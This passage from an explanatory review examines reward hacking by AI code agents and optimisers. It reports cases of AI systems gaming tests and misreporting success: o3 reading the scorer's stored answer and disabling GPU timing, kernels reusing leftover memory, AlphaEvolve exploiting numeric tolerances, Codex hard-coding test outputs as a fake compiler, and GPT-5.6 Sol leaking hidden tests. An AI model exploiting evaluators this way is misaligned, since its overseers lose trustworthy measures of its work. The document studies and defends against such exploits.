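| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 12.7 | 35.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | Ran out of time | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 15.2 |

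SEAL raised the average over the six models from 9.1 to 21.5. Individual runs varied widely, most of all for Doubao, and the models did not make the same number of proposals under each condition. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison of four models with equal numbers of proposals. The average was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of that gain came from being able to go back to an earlier version, even when the decision was based on the agent's own tests. In the larger experiment, however, a gate that used the agent's own tests was on average no better than no gate. The separate contribution of the outside evidence is therefore less certain than the table suggests.

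SEAL also did not make the agents' own scores match their actual performance. In Breakout, the programs still scored between 0.86 and 1.00 on their own tests. In Pong, two of the four models tested with SEAL stayed at −21. The audit can reject a worse successor, but it cannot supply a good strategy the model has not found.

Passing the audit also doesn't prove steady improvement, as the discussion of SEAL in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Each accepted candidate becomes the new standard, so small losses can add up. With a tolerance of 5%, ten successive losses could lower the audit score by 40%. The audit is also a proxy. In one run, a candidate passed the audit with a score that had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, while its score in the final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

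Even when the evaluator is a mathematical proof checker, an agent with write access can weaken the theorem it has to prove or add a convenient assumption. The checker will then correctly accept a proof of the altered statement. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for self-improving agents with formally verified parts, therefore recommends that someone other than the optimising agent control the specification and the evaluation criteria. Someone else then has to find and fix the evaluator's errors, although agents can sometimes do this, as when AIDE², another self-improving system, repaired a faulty scorer.

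## How have code optimisers beaten correctness checks, timers and numerical verifiers?

Most of the evaluators described so far count passed tests or read logs. An optimiser tries to make working code faster, so its evaluator must check that the new code still gives the right answers and then time it. The check must accept small differences in the answers because computers round most of the numbers they calculate, and the same program's running time varies slightly between runs.

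The best-documented cases involve GPU kernels. A GPU is a graphics processor, the kind of chip that now does most machine-learning work. A kernel is a small program that runs on it, for instance to multiply two matrices. Engineers write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs in CUDA, an extension of C and C++. Few people write them well, and a faster kernel saves money every time a model runs, so kernels are an obvious target for automated search.

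### How an evaluator scores a kernel

*KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, contains 250 neural-network tasks, each with a reference implementation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The language model must write its own kernel to replace the reference. The easiest tasks are single operations, the middle level combines a few operations, and the hardest are whole networks.

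A kernel evaluator does roughly this:

```
x = random_inputs(seed)
expected = reference(x)
actual = candidate(x)
correct = all(abs(actual - expected) <= atol + rtol * abs(expected))
speedup = seconds(reference, x) / seconds(candidate, x)
```

The checker runs the reference and the candidate on the same random inputs and compares their outputs number by number. It allows small differences, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a check for exact equality would reject good kernels. The absolute tolerance, `atol`, is a fixed allowance for error, and the relative tolerance, `rtol`, allows more error for larger answers. If the candidate passes, its score is its speed-up over the reference, so a candidate that takes five milliseconds when the reference takes ten scores 2.

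Every line of this sketch can introduce a false result. If the inputs always have the same shape, a kernel that works only for that shape will pass. If the output hardly depends on the inputs, a kernel can ignore them and return a constant. When the correct answers are tiny, the tolerance can allow wrong ones to pass. For example, if the correct answers all lie between −0.01 and 0.01 and the absolute tolerance is 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass.

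A candidate can also pass by returning the reference's answer from leftover memory. The reference and the candidate usually run in the same process, one after the other. When a program releases a block of GPU memory, PyTorch keeps the block and can reuse it without clearing it. A candidate that allocates an empty array for its output may therefore get a block that still contains the reference's answer. If the candidate then writes nothing to the array, its output matches the reference exactly and its measured runtime is very short.

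Timing GPU code is also hard. The CPU sends work to the GPU and carries on without waiting for it to finish. A timer that doesn't wait for the GPU will record only how long it took to send the work. For very small kernels, sending the work can take longer than doing it, so even a timer that waits measures mostly overhead. An ordinary kernel also looks exceptionally fast when the reference kernel is badly written.

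Arithmetic can expose some false timings. Adding two arrays of a billion four-byte numbers and storing the result moves 12 gigabytes. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes per second to or from its main memory, so the job takes at least about 3.6 milliseconds, and a reported time of 0.1 milliseconds must be wrong. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* adds a guideline for checking whether performance claims make sense and lists common forms of reward hacking, such as calling PyTorch's existing operations instead of writing a CUDA kernel.

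### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a search system called the AI CUDA Engineer. The company claimed that the system's kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster (Gareth Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The project page, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reported larger speed-ups of 381 times for instance normalisation, which rescales data inside a network, and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

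The median speed-up over all 250 KernelBench tasks was much lower, at 1.34. A few absurdly high values hardly move a median, so this figure neither supported the headline claims nor showed that anything was wrong with them.

The system first translates a PyTorch operation into a working kernel. It then repeatedly prompts a group of language models for four new kernels and tests and times the results. Each prompt includes up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness check, ordered from slowest to fastest to help the models identify what makes a kernel fast. An incorrect kernel that passed the check would probably appear last, as the best example to imitate.

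Outside users tried the published kernels and could not reproduce the speed-ups. One of them, the Twitter user main_horse, helped establish that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. Kernels could reuse results that an earlier run had left in memory, and so pass the correctness check without doing the computation.

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, had described what looks like the same flaw six days before the date on Sakana's paper. For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR's researchers inspected kernels by hand and removed one result that was "way too fast". They believed that the kernel's output array had landed in the memory that held the reference solution, so the kernel had the answer without computing it. They also discarded 17 kernels that spread their work over several CUDA streams, which are separate queues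 of GPU work. METR's timer could not measure such kernels properly unless they explicitly waited for all their streams to finish.

Sakana had some warning of its own. Halfacree's original article, written before the company's admission, says Sakana had thrown out some early results because the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. Lange and colleagues also report checking their top kernels for accuracy on a range of inputs and for signs of cheating, but these checks evidently missed some cases. The team knew that METR had removed trivial or abnormal tasks from KernelBench, but kept the full set to compare their results with the benchmark's.

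When Lange and colleagues compared search settings on lower triangular multiplication, the best kernel was about 4.4 times as fast as PyTorch, but the speedup claimed on the project page was 147 times. A gap that large should have looked suspicious, even if the runs differed in length and settings.

Sakana's account of the problem grew over a few days. In a revised version of the paper, it thanked main_horse and described the exploit as affecting "a small percentage of cases". In a statement that Halfacree added to his article on 24 February, it referred to "a number of cases" and to further exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It also apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes and promised new results.

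The revised paper still gives the old medians and claims speed-ups of at least 50 times for some operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, gave a much lower estimate to the newspaper Nikkei Asia, whose headline appears in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. He said preliminary results showed an improvement "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1 to 2 times the original speed.

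### What survived a stricter benchmark

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the promised correction as a new paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran an updated version of the system on the 200 easier KernelBench tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13, but it fell to 1.49 after they removed the tasks they considered contaminated. Sakana AI now shows the paper's abstract at the web address where it first announced the AI CUDA Engineer.

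The researchers adapted their filters from METR's. A task had to pass all five:

| What the filter examines | Reason for removing a task | What could otherwise score well |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the outputs | They all lie between −0.01 and 0.01 | A wrong answer hidden by the tolerance |
| Variation in the outputs | Standard deviation below 0.01 across random seeds | A fixed answer |
| Uniformity | Outputs are nearly the same along one dimension | One value copied many times |
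| Effect of the inputs | Outputs change by less than 0.01 when the inputs change | A kernel that ignores its inputs |
| Quality of the reference | Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges it inefficient or redundant | An ordinary kernel compared with poor code |

The filters removed almost 90 of the 200 tasks, mostly because their references were inefficient. This makes the effect on the average harder to interpret than it first appears, as the paper's two printed examples of "cheating" kernels show.

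One kernel multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix. A diagonal matrix has only zeros outside its diagonal, so the kernel can simply scale each row of the other matrix by a single number. It ran 51 times faster than the reference, which did not use this shortcut even though PyTorch has an efficient way to do it. The kernel's answers are correct and the speedup is real, but a programmer could have gained much of the same speed by improving the reference.

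The other example ran almost 124 times faster. Its task ends with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. In this task the list has only one entry, so its share is 1 whatever the input. The kernel writes the 1 directly. Its code still contains the loops for the slow calculation that comes before the softmax, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can leave them out.

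Both kernels give the right answer to the task as written. The fault lies in the choice of task, unlike with a kernel that reads the reference's answer out of memory. The flawed tasks inflated the average from 1.49 to 3.13, but this difference does not measure how many kernels were wrong. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, discussed in the next section, measures hacking in kernel optimisation more directly.

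Lange and colleagues also built a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench. It varies the random seed, the input shapes and how the network's weights are initialised, and a kernel must pass under all of these conditions. Both tolerances are 0.00001. To time a kernel, the evaluator runs it 25 times as a warm-up, then averages the time over 2,000 more runs. The researchers also timed their kernels by several other methods, which gave different exact speed-ups but similar overall results.

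The new tasks come from real networks, and four of the nine include the backward pass, the calculation used to adjust a network's weights during training. These are some of the results for the forward pass on an H100. A value above 1 means the kernel is faster. Compiled PyTorch is the same code run through PyTorch's built-in optimiser.

| Operation | Speed relative to ordinary PyTorch | Speed relative to compiled PyTorch |
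|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm from a Llama language model | 3.93 | 2.39 |
| Convolution, ReLU and pooling | 3.40 | 5.49 |
| ResNet block | 2.49 | 2.59 |
| Feed-forward block from a Llama model | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.91 | 24.87 |
| LayerNorm | 12.52 | 0.18 |

The first three look like useful improvements, and the feed-forward kernel gained almost nothing. For the last two, the speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. The cross-entropy kernel is slower than ordinary PyTorch but appears 25 times faster than the compiled version, which must have been very slow on this task. The LayerNorm kernel is 12 times faster than one baseline and more than five times slower than the other. A note elsewhere in the paper suggests that the two baselines may be swapped in the table for LayerNorm, but the kernel would still be much slower than one of them. For the backward pass, speeds on an H100 ranged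 from 0.97 to 1.20 times that of ordinary PyTorch.

Some of the gains also depended on the input shape or the hardware. The search measured speed on one input shape per task, and the LayerNorm kernel and one other lost some of their advantage on shapes not used in the search. The ResNet kernel kept its advantage on new shapes, but its speed-up over ordinary PyTorch fell from 2.49x to 1.34x on a different Nvidia card, the RTX 4090. None of this is cheating, but tests on one shape and one processor would not have revealed it.

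Before testing a kernel on a GPU, the system uses language models to predict whether it will compile, use memory correctly and produce the right numbers. The researchers tuned each of these checks on 30 kernels, half of them faulty, and reached accuracies of 82%, 80% and 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the checks in place, the share of forward kernels that worked rose from 55–70% to 80–85%. The checks save GPU time, but the numerical one is too weak to replace the GPU test.

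All these figures come from the group that built the optimiser. But the group has released the benchmark and the kernels, so outsiders can retest them, as main_horse did with the first set.

### Timers and answers in METR's tests

The AI CUDA Engineer produced many candidates and kept the fastest, so it had many chances to find an exploit by luck. A single agent can also find one during a single task. In June 2025, Sydney Von Arx and two colleagues at METR described many examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Their main figures concern o3, which OpenAI had released that April.

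METR tested o3 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks in which an agent tries to get the best score it can. The model cheated in 30.4% of its runs. In one task, instead of writing a fast kernel, it searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which the program had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. In another task, where o3 had to speed up a program, it changed the timer so that every run appeared fast.

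The kernel task had two of the weaknesses described above. The code being tested could access the reference answer, and the timer depended on waiting for the kernel to finish. The AI CUDA Engineer's kernels could have picked up an old answer by accident, since they only had to allocate an empty array and fail to fill it. o3's behaviour is much harder to explain as an accident, because its code searches for the answer.

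On HCAST, METR's larger collection of software tasks, o3 reward hacked in less than 1% of its runs. The METR researchers suggest that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because agents there can see the whole scoring function. Zhong and colleagues later found supporting evidence with ImpossibleBench, where hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating. However, HCAST and RE-Bench also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

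Telling a model not to cheat does not always stop it. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a small independent study, adapted one of METR's RE-Bench scenarios and three others, and tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on them. OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often even when its instructions forbade it, and the older o1-preview came second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked more than either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the newer Claude Opus 4, so hacking did not simply increase with each Claude release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models tested, judged all the results using a single prompt, so the ranking is more informative than the exact rates.

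OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models described in these results, and the rates may not hold for newer ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, summarises a broader study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents in use inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. This finding concerns what agents might do across a whole company and includes no hacking rate to compare with o3's 30.4%.

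### AlphaEvolve and lenient mathematics

Lenient numerical checks cause similar trouble when the score is a mathematical quantity instead of a running time. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps those that score well. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues used it in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) to search for mathematical objects with good numerical properties, such as a shape that satisfies an inequality with the best possible constant. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that they tried 67 problems, and that AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several.

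*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a simple evaluator for this kind of search. A candidate program proposes a set of centres. The evaluator rejects malformed output, computes a radius from the centres and returns it as the score. It may subtract a small penalty if the result is numerically unstable. No other part of AlphaEvolve's search depends on geometry.

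Suppose a program searches for the largest radius at which a given number of equal circles fit into a square without overlapping. Two circles of radius r do not overlap if their centres are at least 2r apart. To allow for rounding errors, a programmer might accept any distance of at least 2r − 0.000001. The search can then make every radius up to 0.0000005 too large and still pass. That is harmless for most purposes, but if the new packing is only slightly better than the best known one, the whole improvement may come from this allowance.

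Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians on the AlphaEvolve study, described on his blog in November 2025 how the system exploited a numerical verifier. The team was looking for polygons in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. Their first verifier accepted distances as equal if they agreed to a high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the vertices in almost the same place, so the verifier treated the distances between them as equal, and the arrangement scored well without solving the problem.

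A smaller tolerance would not have helped much, since the search could have moved the points closer together. Tao recommended exact or interval arithmetic, counting the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain. Exact arithmetic works with whole numbers, fractions or algebraic expressions and never rounds them. If all the points have whole-number coordinates, for example, the squares of the distances are whole numbers, so a program can check exactly whether two of them are equal.

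Interval arithmetic replaces each rounded number with a range that must contain the true value. If the distance between two centres lies between 2.0000001 and 2.0000003, circles of radius 1 cannot overlap, because the lower end is above 2. If the range runs from 1.9999999 to 2.0000001, the circles might overlap, so a strict verifier rejects the packing. This sometimes rejects a valid packing in which the circles just touch, but a search can usually avoid that by making the circles very slightly smaller.

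The polygon problem is harder to verify. Interval arithmetic alone cannot confirm that two distances are equal, as the team wanted, because their ranges can overlap even if the distances differ, however narrow the ranges are. It can rule out solutions whose distances clearly differ, and exact arithmetic can decide the remaining cases if the coordinates allow it.

The penalty for numerical instability in the 2026 example is a weaker measure than either. It lowers the score of a fragile solution, but a false gain larger than the penalty would still raise the score overall. Tao noted that his team had to put considerable work into building verifiers that AlphaEvolve could not exploit, and each new problem may need its own verifier. Even then, a high score shows only that one particular object has the property in question, and a mathematician still has to prove any general statement that the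 object suggests.

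## How common is it, and does more self-improvement make it worse?

People found most of the cases so far by investigating strange results. To measure how often exploitation happens, researchers have to check every program in the same way. Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, did this in three studies from 2026, scoring each program with an evaluator visible to the optimiser and then with a more realistic one hidden from it.

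In the earliest study, the difference between the two scores grew as the search went on. In the latest study, an agent that rewrote its own code for eight days hacked less at the end than at the start, but the system kept only rewrites with better hidden scores.

### Gains that disappear in use

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses 43 tasks from KernelBench and ten from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest problems in scheduling, packing and similar areas. In the kernel tasks, the visible score is the kernel's speed-up when it runs alone, and the hidden score is the speed-up in training a whole neural network that uses the kernel. In the ALE-Bench tasks, the visible score covers a limited set of test cases and the hidden score covers the full set.

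Three language models worked on each task in three separate runs of 100 steps, guided by the visible score. The models never edited the search program, so they were not self-improving in the sense used here, despite the paper's title.

An optimisation counts as hacking if it improves the visible score but not the hidden one. For a kernel, this means it beats the reference when run alone, but training gets no faster or crashes. For example, a kernel can leave out the gradients, the values that training uses to adjust the network's weights. It then runs faster in the isolated test because it does less work, but it can't be used for training.

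By this rule, 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench optimisations were hacks. These totals appear to combine the ordinary search with four variants in which the model sometimes reviewed its own work for signs of hacking. The ordinary search alone had rates of 78.5% and 44.1%. The table breaks these down by model.

| Model | Hacking rate, kernels | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
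| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on kernels and the lowest on contest problems, so no model was the worst on both. The contest ranking is based on only ten problems and could easily change. The rates also don't measure the size of each false gain. GPT-5.1 Codex hacked least often on kernels but had the largest average difference between its visible and hidden gains.

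The kernel rule can count a correct, faster kernel as a hack. If an operation takes 2% of the training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 1%, which ordinary variation in timing could hide. The 73.8% is therefore the share of optimisations whose gains did not carry over to training, and the share that exploited the evaluator is probably smaller.

### Longer searches

The paper also tracks hacking over the course of the kernel runs, where its measure rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but the main text describes them as the gap between success on the visible score and success on the hidden one.

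These two quantities are related. Let V be the share of tasks with a visible gain and R the share with a hidden gain. Then

V − R = H − E,

where H is the share with only a visible gain (the hacking rate) and E is the share with only a hidden gain. If every kernel that speeds up training is also faster alone, E is zero and the two descriptions agree. Otherwise the gap understates the hacking rate. Every run lasted 100 steps, so a hacking rate at step 100 should be close to the overall 73.8%. The published 57.8% is well below that, and the paper does not explain the difference.

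Under either description, the rise could happen even if later improvements are no more likely to be false, because a task can count as a hack only once it has a visible gain, and more tasks reach that point as the search goes on. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks have a visible gain after 10 steps, and 10 of those gains are real. After 100 steps, 80 tasks have a visible gain, and 20 of those gains are real. The gap between visible and real gains has doubled from 30 to 60 percentage points, but three quarters of the visible gains are false both times.

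The researchers think the mix of legitimate and false gains changes, with most of the legitimate ones coming early. The two percentages alone are not enough to confirm this, but they do mean that an engineer who runs the search longer should expect more of the tasks to end with a false gain.

Longer optimisation can make results worse, as in the collapsing rewards that Skalse and colleagues describe. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which the proxy was a neural network trained to score outputs and a separate "gold" model measured quality. Its numbers do not transfer to code, because the gold standard was synthetic and the curve depended on the optimisation method.

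### Large programs and a false compiler

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks in which an agent writes a whole system from a specification, rather than a short kernel. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines. The largest is an operating-system kernel, with a reference solution of about 110,000 lines.

The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables and whether it can group rows. A hidden test may use one query that does both. The specification tells the agent that users will combine features, so a correct program should pass both sets. The "reward hacking gap" is

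Δ = s_val − s_test,

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test is the share of hidden tests. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points.

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs with three coding agents and several language models. Most agents got nearly full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points under all three search methods.

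The gap also grew with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points below 10,000 lines and 100 points above 25,000 lines.

Length is a rough guide at best, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The 2,000 runs also cover only 30 tasks, eight of them above 25,000 lines. Time may matter too, because a typical search took two to four hours whatever the task, which is very little for an operating system.

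The clearest exploit came from the C compiler task. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. OpenAI's agent Codex took the visible test programs, ran them through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved their outputs in a table. Its own "compiler" then worked like this, in simplified form:

```
def compile(source):
    output = saved_outputs[hash(source)]
    return assembly_that_prints(output)
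```

The hash is a short code computed from a program's text, and it identifies each visible test. The function uses the hash to look up the right answer in a table, then returns instructions that print it. It never translates anything, so it fails on every program that isn't in the table.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler:

| Candidate | Length | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
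|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table | 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The search compared only the visible scores, so it selected the lookup table over the genuine compiler, which it would have kept if it had compared the hidden scores. Continuing the search made the result worse, since a run that stopped earlier would have returned a partly working program.

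This was an extreme case. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at every step and did not find that longer searches always widen it. The typical gap never disappeared, and with Codex and Claude Code it rose late in the search. The gap in the worst tenth of runs often grew too. Under a method modelled on Karpathy's Autoresearch, which keeps the single best version so far, the typical gap stayed fairly flat.

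### Is a gap the same as a hack?

A program can fail hidden tests because it exploited the visible ones or because it is incomplete. The gap formula does not distinguish between these causes, but SpecBench's results suggest that incomplete programs are much more common. When Zhao and colleagues inspected programs and sorted them by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, and most failures involved features that did not work together or cases that the agent had overlooked.

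One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its code handled each kind of query separately, and the part that grouped rows could not find columns that came from a join. The researchers do not regard this as deliberate hacking.

The finding that stronger models have smaller gaps needs the same caution. Strength was measured by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Nearly all the models had close to full marks on the visible tests, so the gap was roughly 100% minus the score on the hidden tests. Saying that stronger models hack less is then almost the same as saying that they write better programs. The result is therefore compatible with PostTrainBench, where the highest-scoring agent received the most flags for breaking rules, because an agent can write more complete software and still cheat more often when it sees a way to do so.

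Another compiler illustrates the difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, in 186,000 lines of Rust. Its development relied on GCC's test suite and never used SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests for compilers and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it accepted but should have rejected.

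Zhao and colleagues treat this as reward hacking under human guidance. Incomplete testing seems a better description, because GCC's suite checks only valid programs and nobody had tested the compiler on invalid ones. Of the task's 299 hidden tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid code, while the visible tests cover ordinary language features. A compiler that handled every valid program but rejected nothing would have a gap of about 20 points without exploiting anything. The comparison also favors this compiler, since 150 of the hidden tests come from the GCC suite that its developers had used.

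A small gap can also be misleading. Some compilers in the main experiment had a gap of zero because they did not work at all and failed both the visible and hidden tests.

Whatever its cause, the gap is useful to developers as a measure of how far the visible score overstates a program's quality, but it does not show how often agents exploit their evaluators.

### An agent selected on hidden scores

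Unlike these two studies, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let an agent rewrite itself, using a system called AIDE² that has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve the code for a task, guided by a score it can see, until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. The budget covers the agent's calls to a language model and the cost of running its solutions, so an agent cannot earn a better grade by spending more.

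The system then scores the agent's chosen solutions on hidden data and averages the results to get the agent's grade. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the grades and rewrites the code of the best inner agent so far. The system keeps the rewrite only if it earns a higher grade.

In the main run, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The outer agent could see the grades, so it might have learned to exploit them. But the gains look real, because the final agent also matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks not used for selection. On ALE-Bench, for instance, it scored 1,790, against 1,536 for the starting agent and 1,511 for the human-built one.

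The hidden scores affected which rewrites survived. Across three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the best agent so far on the visible score, so a system that relied on that score might have accepted them. Some of these differences may be noise, because the same agent's grade varies from run to run.

Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, which were not among the selection tasks. Each agent optimised kernels for speed in isolation, and the researchers put them into the training code of three kinds of network, which gave 38 kernel-network pairs. They counted a pair as a hack if the kernel showed a speed-up of more than 1.02 times when run alone, but either crashed in training or kept less than half of that speed-up.

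| Agent | Hacking rate | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 of 38 |
| After 47 steps | 39% | 15 of 38 |
| After 85 steps (final) | 32% | 12 of 38 |
| Built by Weco's engineers | 39% | 15 of 38 |

The 55% is not comparable with the 73.8% in the earlier kernel study, which used stronger models, five times as many steps and a different definition of a hack. Both definitions can count a sound kernel as a hack. For example, if an operation takes up 10% of the training time and a new kernel makes it four times as fast, training becomes only about 1.08 times as fast, which is less than half of the kernel's speed-up under any reading of the rule.

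The sample is only 38 pairs. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 70% for the starting agent and from about 19% to 47% for the final one. Pairs that share a kernel are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. The final agent and the human-built one differ by only three pairs. All the discovered agents in this test came from a single run, so it is unclear whether another run would lower the rate.

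Nobody knows which rewrite lowered the hacking rate, if any did. The final agent includes a fixed instruction that tells the model that a hidden evaluation will score its work and that it should prefer robust solutions. That instruction might account for much of the change, and an engineer could add it to any agent without eight days of search. Another rewrite penalised suspiciously high scores, but the researchers replayed the runs and found that it never changed which solution the agent chose. The rate would also fall if the final agent found fewer fast kernels, because a kernel that is slow alone cannot count as a hack. The paper reports the hacking rates but not the speed-ups behind them.

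The study also had no comparison run that selected agents on visible scores. It therefore shows that self-improvement need not increase hacking, but it cannot show that the hidden evaluation kept hacking from increasing.

The repair of the faulty scorer is similarly ambiguous. One task had a hidden scoring script that crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. The final agent's code includes a small patch that keeps one failure from spoiling the rest. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. The patch was legitimate, but it could also raise the agent's score, because a solution that failed one case could now earn credit for the others. Selecting agents by their grades would favour such a patch whether or not it made the score more accurate. The patch also means that code written by the system under evaluation could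 affect how the hidden scorer ran.

All three studies come from Weco AI, and four researchers worked on all of them. The company built both the AIDE agents and the tests that measure their hacking. It has published results that reflect badly on its own search method, including the false compiler, but another group still needs to confirm the trends with different agents and tasks.

### Rates from other tests

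Other organisations have measured how often single agents cheat, and their results range from under 1% to nearly 80%. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11% and xAI's Grok had a rate of 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In 25 scenarios from the AI security company Gray Swan, Opus 5.5 hacked 4.1% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, as Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports. Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and controls the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

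Cheating rates differ widely between models, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating. The same model's rate also differs between the two tests, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model.

A long search can be likely to produce a hack even when a single attempt rarely does. Suppose each candidate has a 0.8% chance of containing a hack, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 100 candidates contains a hack is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. If the hack scores higher than legitimate solutions, the search will keep it.

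### How cheating distorts a measurement of ability

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR measures capability with the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model would complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the model attempts each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and people then look for suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide how to score them. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

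In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In some tasks the model could submit intermediate attempts, and it packed code into them that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR tried three ways of scoring such runs:

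| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each way of handling a run in which the model cheated can mislead. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

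According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more. When a model succeeds on nearly all the tasks, the curve has no clear point where it crosses 50%, so the estimate depends on extrapolation beyond the longest tasks. Rescoring a few long runs can therefore move the estimate by hundreds of hours.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly four and a half doublings. In METR's earlier results, the time horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the choice of how to score cheating changes the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. On the lowest estimate, the model was roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure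 it*.

METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR also cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may lie in the test itself.

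METR's reviewers could find the cheating and decide how to count it. In an automatic search without such reviewers, any exploit that the evaluator fails to detect counts as a success, and the search may build its next candidates on it.

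## What do the cases have in common, and why does it happen?

These exploits have three main explanations. They may be chance variations that the search kept because they scored well. They may arise when a model rewrites code and accidentally leaves out a limit. Or they may reflect behavior that a model learned in training.

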